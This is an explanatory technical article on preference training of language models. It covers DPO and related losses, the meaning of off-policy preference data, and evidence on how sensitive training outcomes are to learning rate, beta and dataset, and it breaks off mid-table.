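# Off-policy preference data and the sensitivity of alignment training

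## How models are trained on preference pairs

Preference training comes late in building a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and adjust the model until it is more likely to produce responses like the better one. They often reuse pairs from public collections, whose responses come from other models, from people or from an older version of the model being trained. Such data is off-policy, meaning that the current model did not write it. This mismatch could lower the trained model's quality on average. It could also make the outcome fragile, so that a slightly different setting or random seed produces a noticeably different model. Either effect could occur without the other, and both depend on how training uses each pair.

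### The model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of those steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_1$ to $y_T$ its tokens in order, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models by treating the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms. A response of 50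 tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, has a log-probability of about −50.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to raise the probability of each response $y$ given its prompt $x$. They then keep two copies of the fine-tuned model. Preference training changes one copy, called the policy. The other copy, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen, and the policy should remain fairly close to it.

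The next stage trains on *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_w$ ("winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ ("losing"). A person or another model chooses between the responses. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as the reason the field turned to preference data.

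### From verdicts to a training goal

Most methods connect verdicts to quality through the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The model is an idealization, because real judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that pattern.

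In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the policy to score well on it. The policy's goal is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and it is zero only when the two agree. Beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because a policy with no penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

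This goal has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the quantity to minimize for each prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

$$\text{with}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

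The term $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. It does not depend on the policy, so only the KL term is left to minimize, which is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

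### The DPO loss

The solution is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed, gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The next step is to put this into the Bradley-Terry formula for the chosen and the rejected response. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, so it cancels, and what remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and choosing the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable, yields the DPO loss:

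$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{with}\quad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs in the dataset. The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response $y$ relative to the reference model.

The quantity $\beta\,h(y)$ is the *implicit reward* of a response, and the difference inside the brackets is the implicit reward margin. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) state in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, learning the best policy is equivalent to learning the true preferences. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy does not need to generate text during training.

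Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore move the model most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a model repeat one word over and over.

Suppose a pair has these log-probabilities partway through training:

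| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −45 |
| Policy | −48 | −46 |
| Policy minus reference | +2 | −1 |

The gap between the two log-ratios is 2 − (−1) = 3. Beta then decides how much the loss makes of it.

| | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward margin | 0.3 | 3 |
| Modelled chance that the chosen response wins | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| Loss | 0.554 | 0.049 |
| Weight on the update | 0.043 | 0.047 |

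At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the gap in log-ratios between the two responses is 0 and the loss is 0.693 whatever beta is. At beta 1, the loss falls to 0.049 when the gap reaches 3, which changes the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of about 20. At beta 0.1, the same loss requires a gap of 30, which changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{13}$. In this sense, a low beta ties the policy only loosely to the reference model.

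The policy in this example still gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the chosen one, because the reference model so heavily favoured the rejected response. Such cases are common. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that their DPO models gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs.

### Two other losses: IPO and SimPO

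Identity preference optimization (IPO) comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They questioned the assumption that rewards for single responses can stand in for preferences between pairs. They also had a practical worry, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes: without a separate reward model to smooth things out, DPO may regularize too little and end in a policy that always gives the same answer. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. IPO instead sets a fixed target for the gap between the two log-ratios:

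$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter $\tau$ plays the same role as beta. For the pair above, $\tau=0.1$ sets a target gap of 5, so training would widen the current gap of 3, while $\tau=1$ sets a target of 0.5, so training would shrink it. The target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the margin must therefore be large enough to overcome whatever bias the reference model started with. Here the reference model favours the rejected response by 5, so even a perfect fit at $\tau=0.1$ would only bring the two responses to a tie.

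SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, and it adds a margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen response should win:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

If the chosen response above has 40 tokens and the rejected one 46, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.2 and −1.0. At beta 2 and gamma 1, values that Meng and colleagues used for one of their Llama 3 models, the loss is 1.62. SimPO still scores the rejected response higher, although DPO at beta 1 treats the pair as almost learned. SimPO's loss contains no reference model, so its beta only scales the reward and doesn't hold the policy near one. Meng and colleagues say the policy stays close to its starting point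 anyway, partly because of a small learning rate and varied data.

They reported clear gains for SimPO over DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) later tuned a range of losses under one protocol, trying at least six values of beta and four learning rates in each scenario. They found that the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. The choice of loss probably matters less than the original papers suggested.

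### Methods that score fresh responses: PPO and GRPO

DPO, IPO and SimPO can all train on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas the main reinforcement learning methods need responses that the policy generates during training.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method in RLHF, samples responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model minus a KL penalty, and makes the better ones more probable in limited steps, using a second network (the value function) to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with those of its peers, so it needs no value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the comparison as

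$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The result $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the whole signal lies in the comparison within the group.

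### What the practitioner has to set

Anyone who runs DPO has to fix at least five things before training starts.

| Setting | What it does | Values for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scales each change to the parameters. Too low and the policy barely moves; too high and it can lose abilities it had. | Rafailov and colleagues: $10^{-6}$. Meng and colleagues: best of four from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
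| Beta | Fixes how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model. | Rafailov and colleagues: 0.1, or 0.5 for summarization. Meng and colleagues: best of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Batch size | Sets how many pairs go into each update. Larger batches give steadier but fewer updates. | Rafailov and colleagues: 64. Meng and colleagues: 128, after trying 32 and 64 |
| Number of epochs | Sets how often training passes through the whole dataset. More passes fit the pairs more closely and carry the policy further. | Meng and colleagues: 1, after trying 2 and 3 |
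| Seed | Fixes the random choices, such as the order of the pairs. It has no better or worse value in principle. | Arbitrary |

The settings interact because beta scales both the margin and every update, so changing it can alter how fast the model trains as well as where the loss levels off. The learning rate also follows a schedule. Rafailov and colleagues raised it from zero over the first 150 steps, while Meng and colleagues used a warm-up followed by a gradual decline. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing no significant tuning, but Meng and colleagues called tuning crucial for every offline method they tried.

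### The usual benchmark and the usual dataset

Much of the evidence on preference training rests on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo (an OpenAI model from 2023), each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

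Judges of this kind favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model answered, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. This *length-controlled win rate* ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same concise and verbose prompts. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models and a p-value of 0.07, some of that gain may be due to chance.

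In experiments by Meng and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 15.1% after DPO and 21.5% after SimPO. With 805 instructions, the choice of instructions alone gives a plain win rate a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. That figure excludes variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the training.

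The usual training data comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023), which collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, it picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and collected a response from each, for a total of 255,864. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the scores gives about 340,000 pairs. Training on one pair per instruction with a batch size of 128 takes only about 500 updates per epoch. Because GPT-4 supplies the labels and a closely related model judges AlpacaEval 2, a high score on that benchmark after training on UltraFeedback partly reflects agreement with one family of judges.

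Researchers use the UltraFeedback dataset in two ways, and Meng and colleagues did both. They trained the models they had fine-tuned from base models on the dataset's original responses, which other models had written. For models that already came with instruction tuning, they kept only the prompts. Each of these models wrote five responses to every prompt, and PairRM, a ranking model, picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.

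## What makes preference data off-policy

Preference data can be off-policy because another model wrote the responses, or because the model being trained wrote them before its latest updates. Every update changes the policy, so even a model's own responses become off-policy as training continues. Meng and colleagues, for example, fixed all their training responses before preference training began, including those that the models had written themselves.

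### Who wrote the responses, and when

*PLaMo-100B* (2024), a report on a Japanese language model, defines on-policy and off-policy data only by which model produced the responses. Data is on-policy if they came from the model being trained, and off-policy if they came from a different model.

Definitions from reinforcement learning depend on when the responses were sampled. *BPO* (2024) calls a method offline if it trains on a static dataset, online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the policy, and on-policy only if the samples always come from the policy's current distribution. A method can therefore be both online and off-policy, for instance when it reuses responses from a few hundred updates earlier. Zhao and colleagues also classify responses replayed from earlier policies as off-policy.

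Crossing the two questions gives this grid:

| Writer | Offline: fixed before training | Iterative: refreshed in a few rounds | Semi-online: refreshed every few steps | Online: refreshed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or another model | Off-policy | Off-policy | Off-policy | Off-policy |
| The model being trained | On-policy at first, then less and less so | On-policy at the start of each round | Close to on-policy throughout | On-policy |

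Collecting new responses from people or another model may improve their quality but does not bring them closer to the policy's own. Data is *self-generated* if the model being trained wrote the responses, regardless of when, and it is on-policy as long as the policy stays close to the version that wrote them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives the Llama 3 models as an example of iterative training, in which Meta ran several rounds of DPO, each with new samples and an updated reference model.

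### One dataset, three labels

Papers use different labels for responses that are sampled once from the starting model and then used for training. Matrenok and colleagues call this data off-policy and reserve "offline" for responses from people or a stronger model. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, builds its preference pairs from such one-time samples but calls the method offline.

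Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, call this data on-policy. Their abstract describes on-policy sampling as happening inside the training loop, but in their experiments they sample two responses per prompt at the start of each round, then train on them for a full epoch. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, divide alignment into "online on-policy" and "offline off-policy", and this data doesn't fit neatly into either category.

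One team's "on-policy beats off-policy" may therefore be the same finding as another team's "off-policy beats offline". Readers have to check a paper's sampling procedure to know which comparison it made.

### Measuring the gap

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the training responses. Three quantities describe how far it lies from the policy $\pi_\theta$:

- **Log-likelihood** is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the training responses, often divided by their length in tokens.
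- **The density ratio** is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. It equals 1 for every response when the data is exactly on-policy.
- **KL divergence** here compares the policy with $\mu$ instead of the reference model, and it can run in either direction.

Take a prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | Probability in the data | Probability under the policy | Density ratio | Log-likelihood under the policy |
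|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.3 | −2.41 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.017 | −4.61 |

The training responses have an average log-likelihood of −3.50 under the policy, compared with −0.36 for the policy's own samples. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ is 2.60, mostly because C is common in the data but the policy almost never writes it. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu)$, is 1.83 because the policy nearly always writes A, which is rare in the data. Theories of coverage use a related ratio with the best policy's probability in the numerator, as in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

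In principle, weighting each training response by its density ratio corrects for the gap. But in ten training responses, A would appear about once and carry nine tenths of the total weight. The imbalance is far worse for real text because the ratios of single tokens multiply. A ratio of 1.1 per token becomes about $2.6\times10^{12}$ over 300 tokens. Liu and colleagues mention such degenerate weights as a drawback of the approach.

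The density ratio is easy to confuse with the ratio inside the DPO loss, which compares the policy with the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the two by giving the training responses their own distribution. DPO's ratio starts at 1 for every response, even those the policy was unlikely to write. The loss has no term for $\mu$, so it treats a pair the same way regardless of who wrote it.

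$\mu$ is often unknown because nobody can compute the probability that a human annotator, or a closed model such as GPT-4, would write a given answer. Log-likelihood is the practical choice because it needs only the policy. Liu and colleagues, for example, judge offline data by its average token likelihood under the reference model at the start of training. But a low value does not always mean a large gap. In the example above, 0.90 of the 3.50 comes from the variety of the data itself and would remain even if the policy matched the data perfectly.

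*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, reports a score called implicit preference strength, on which large negative values indicate a large gap. Off-policy pairs from an existing human-feedback dataset averaged −58.5, while two sets of on-policy pairs averaged 12.4 and 45.6. The scores overlapped widely, however. The off-policy scores had a standard deviation of 147, and 44% of the pairs in one of the on-policy sets also scored below zero.

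### How likely a policy finds its own samples

To measure the gap, Sun and colleagues took 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with two responses from the dataset and two sampled from the policy. For each prompt, they made all four comparisons between an on-policy and an off-policy response and counted how often the policy gave its own sample the higher probability. If both sets of responses came from the same distribution, this would happen about 50% of the time.

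| Model | Before preference training | After a round on UltraFeedback's responses | After a round on its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.1% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 88.8% | 89.6% | 96.5% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The share ranged from 84.3% to 96.5%, so UltraFeedback's responses were clearly off-policy for all nine policies. After a round of DPO on those same responses, the share fell only for Phi-2, by 2.6 points.

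The exact percentages probably overstate the difference. Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely tokens, which makes the policy's responses more probable than unrestricted samples. They also don't describe a correction for length. Without one, short responses have an advantage because every extra token lowers a response's probability. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, since Zephyr's share barely moved after a round of training on UltraFeedback's responses, even though its average AlpacaEval answer grew from 824 characters to 1,903. A wide gap also doesn't settle which data to use, since on-policy data did not work better for all three models.

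### Hard cases

Pairs sampled once from the starting model are strictly on-policy only for the first update. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an epoch covers 61,135 prompts in batches of 128, so the last of about 478 updates uses responses from the model as it was 477 updates earlier. How far the policy has moved by then depends on the learning rate and beta.

This drift is easy to measure because the model that wrote the responses is also the reference model. If the team sampled from its full distribution, DPO's log-ratio $h(y)$ is the log of the density ratio. A response with $h=2$ is now about 7.4 times as likely as when the model wrote it, and the policy would practically never write a response with $h=-30$ again. Selection matters much less. In some settings, Matrenok and colleagues paired the best of six samples with the worst, which can make a response at most six times as common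 among the chosen ones as among ordinary samples.

A pair can also have two writers. In SPIN, a method that *PLaMo-100B* describes, the chosen response comes from a teacher and the rejected one from the model being trained. It makes more sense to classify each response than the pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed a version in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. When the implicit reward margin is small, the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is close to one half, and the average DPO update is roughly

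$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The rejected responses come from the policy itself, and for such samples the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The term for the rejected response therefore drops out, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and, at the next order, a small KL penalty. Experiments by Pan and colleagues fit this analysis. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, against 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Although the rejected responses were on-policy, nearly all of the learning came from the off-policy chosen responses.

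Fine-tuning can also reduce the measured distance between a model and data it didn't write. Matrenok and colleagues ran their experiments with and without a preliminary epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This step raises the probability of those responses, and the fine-tuned model then serves as both the starting policy and the reference model. The data is still off-policy because the model didn't write it, but the gap in log-likelihood is smaller. The gap may shrink less for the rejected responses, which this step does not train on. Any samples the model wrote before this step now come from an older version, so a team that wants on-policy data has to sample again.

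### Other faults in preference data

Several other problems can look like a shift in the responses, and generating new responses does not necessarily fix them.

Prompts can shift between training and deployment. For example, a model trained on short factual questions may later receive requests for code. *TPO* (2026) treats this shift as one of three levels at which deployment can differ from training, along with the mix of groups and the preferences themselves. Collecting new responses to the old prompts does not fix this problem. Sun and colleagues used the same prompts for all their datasets, so differences in prompts cannot explain their results.

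Whether a dataset is off-policy doesn't determine how good its responses are. Matrenok and colleagues used two off-policy datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. UltraFeedback's responses were weaker overall than those of their starting models, while Magpie-Air's came from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues compared two datasets that contained no on-policy responses. Their model reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.8% with the weaker chosen responses and 34.5% with the better ones. When self-generated data beats a public dataset, it may do so simply because the model writes better answers than the dataset contains.

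Both on-policy and off-policy data can have wrong labels. If GPT-4 labels one dataset and a small ranking model labels the other, a comparison of the datasets also reflects differences between the labellers. Sun and colleagues avoided this by relabelling UltraFeedback with PairRM, the model that labelled their on-policy pairs. The source of the responses may still affect how noisy the labels are. Two samples from one model are often of similar quality, and under the Bradley-Terry model the label is nearly random when the reward gap is near zero.

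Finally, a reward model can be used to score text unlike the text it was trained on. Matrenok and colleagues scored responses with ArmoRM, a reward model with a bias towards long answers. Its developers had reduced this bias on UltraFeedback's outputs, but it returned on responses that differed from those outputs. This mismatch is between the responses and the reward model's training data, and self-generated responses can make it worse if they differ more from that data than the original responses do.

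## How sensitive offline preference training is

Teams that train on fixed preference pairs usually report the score of their best run. Readers cannot tell from that score how much worse the model would have been with a different learning rate, beta or seed. Several groups have used large grids of runs to measure the effect of learning rate and beta, mostly with off-policy pairs. Repeats of the same run with a new seed are much rarer.

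### Measuring sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, a team trains the same model on the same data many times and changes only the settings or the seed. Four quantities describe the result:

- The *spread* is the gap between the best and the worst score on a grid of settings.
- The *tolerance* is the range of settings that score within a point of the best.
- The *failure share* is the proportion of runs that end below the starting model.
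- The *seed standard deviation* is the typical variation between runs that differ only in their seed.

A method can have the better peak and the worse spread. Suppose methods A and B both start from a model with a win rate of 15% and reach these win rates:

| Learning rate | A, beta 0.01 | A, beta 0.05 | A, beta 0.1 | B, beta 0.01 | B, beta 0.05 | B, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 24 | 21 | 18 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
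| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 30 | 25 | 20 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 11 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 27 | 26 |

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 30 | 27 |
| Average score | 21.7 | 25.3 |
| Spread | 19 | 4 |
| Settings within a point of the best | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Runs below the starting model | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

A is the better choice for a team that can run the whole grid. A team that tries only one setting, chosen at random, can expect 21.7% from A and 25.3% from B. If it tries three settings and keeps the best, B is still slightly ahead, at 26.5% against 26.0%, and A overtakes B only at four tries.

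Spread, tolerance and failure share all depend on the grid. Adding extreme settings can only widen the spread, so a fair comparison of two methods needs equally wide grids. Seed noise also makes neighbouring cells harder to tell apart, and measuring that noise takes many runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate. With ten runs, it narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

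### The landscape of learning rate and beta

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) mapped DPO's results on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model on the same instructions, then ran DPO for one epoch on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public dataset from the Olmo project. With 258,622 training pairs and a batch size of 128, each run took about 2,031 updates. They tested every model at the same nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × $10^{-6}$ with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and added more settings for a total of 10 to 18 per model. All the responses were off-policy because the pairs were created before the fine-tuned models.

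Mahadik and colleagues scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks on which another language model judges the answers. The other seven are static tests, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. To combine the scores, they rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the settings, then averaged them across benchmarks.

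The settings had a large effect. In part of the 4B grid, where learning rate and beta each vary eightfold, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on an Elo scale, a rating derived from pairwise comparisons, so the best model should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the fine-tuned starting model, equivalent to a 73.3% win rate. The spread between settings was about 1.7 times this gain from the whole training stage. These figures imply that the worst settings left the model about 119 points below its starting point, so it would lose roughly two-thirds of comparisons with the starting model.

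The best settings also depended on model size and on the benchmarks used to choose them:

| Qwen3 size | Settings tried | Best on all benchmarks | Best on chat | Best on static tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $8\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 10 | $8\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 |
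| 4B | 18 | $2\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-7}$, beta 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 |
| 8B | 15 | $1\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-7}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 |
| 14B | 17 | $4\times10^{-7}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-7}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.02 |

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate was twenty times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. The best beta was mostly 0.01, the lowest value in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower. Several of the best learning rates were also at the edge of their grids. At 8B, the best learning rate for chat was ten times lower than the best for the static tests.

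### When settings fail to transfer

Teams often tune on a small model and reuse the settings on a larger one. To measure what this costs, Mahadik and colleagues used normalized regret:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{best score}-\text{score obtained}}{\text{best score}-\text{worst score}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Among the nine shared settings, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ with a beta of 0.01 gave the best overall score at both 0.6B and 1.7B. The same setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, almost as bad as the worst setting, but only 0.287 at 8B. Distance in model size therefore does not predict whether a setting will carry over. The direction of transfer also matters. The best 4B setting had a regret of 0.784 at 14B, while the best 14B setting had a regret of 0.251 at 4B.

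On the chat benchmarks, the two smallest models form one group and the three largest form another. Rank correlation is 1 when two models put the settings in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. It was 0.70 between the two smallest models, between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three largest, and negative for every pair of models from different groups. The result at 0.6B is less reliable because two judge models disagreed about which settings were better there (a correlation of −0.27). From 1.7B upwards, the judges agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 or more.

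Settings did not transfer reliably between model families either. The rankings of the nine settings were positively correlated between Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2-1B (0.67), but negatively correlated between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B (−0.67) and between the two 8B models (−0.40).

The loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide to good settings, although it takes little compute to measure. Choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and at 0.6B that setting was the worst of all. One likely reason is that the held-out loss measures how well the policy separates responses that others wrote, while the benchmarks measure the quality of the policy's own responses. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. Short trial runs were a better guide.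 After 600 updates, about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings already had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking.

### The same models on another dataset

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table gives the best setting for each dataset and the regret from using it on the other.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
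|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | $2\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | $1\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | $1\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, beta 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

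For the two largest models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. The content of the pairs could explain this, but so could run length. UltraFeedback is smaller, so an epoch took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to get as far. Run length probably does not explain everything, because after 600 updates on Dolci the 8B model's settings already ranked in a similar order to the final one (a correlation of 0.76). That final order favoured a lower learning rate than UltraFeedback did.

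Both datasets are off-policy, so the best setting can reverse even when the data stays off-policy. If a comparison of data sources uses the same learning rate and beta for both datasets, the better result may come from the dataset that happens to suit those values. A fair test has to tune the learning rate and beta separately for each dataset or report results across the whole grid for both.

### Sweeps with other models and losses

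Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar dependence in their own sweeps, with betas from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. These settings gave DPO its best results:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Beta |
|---|---|---|
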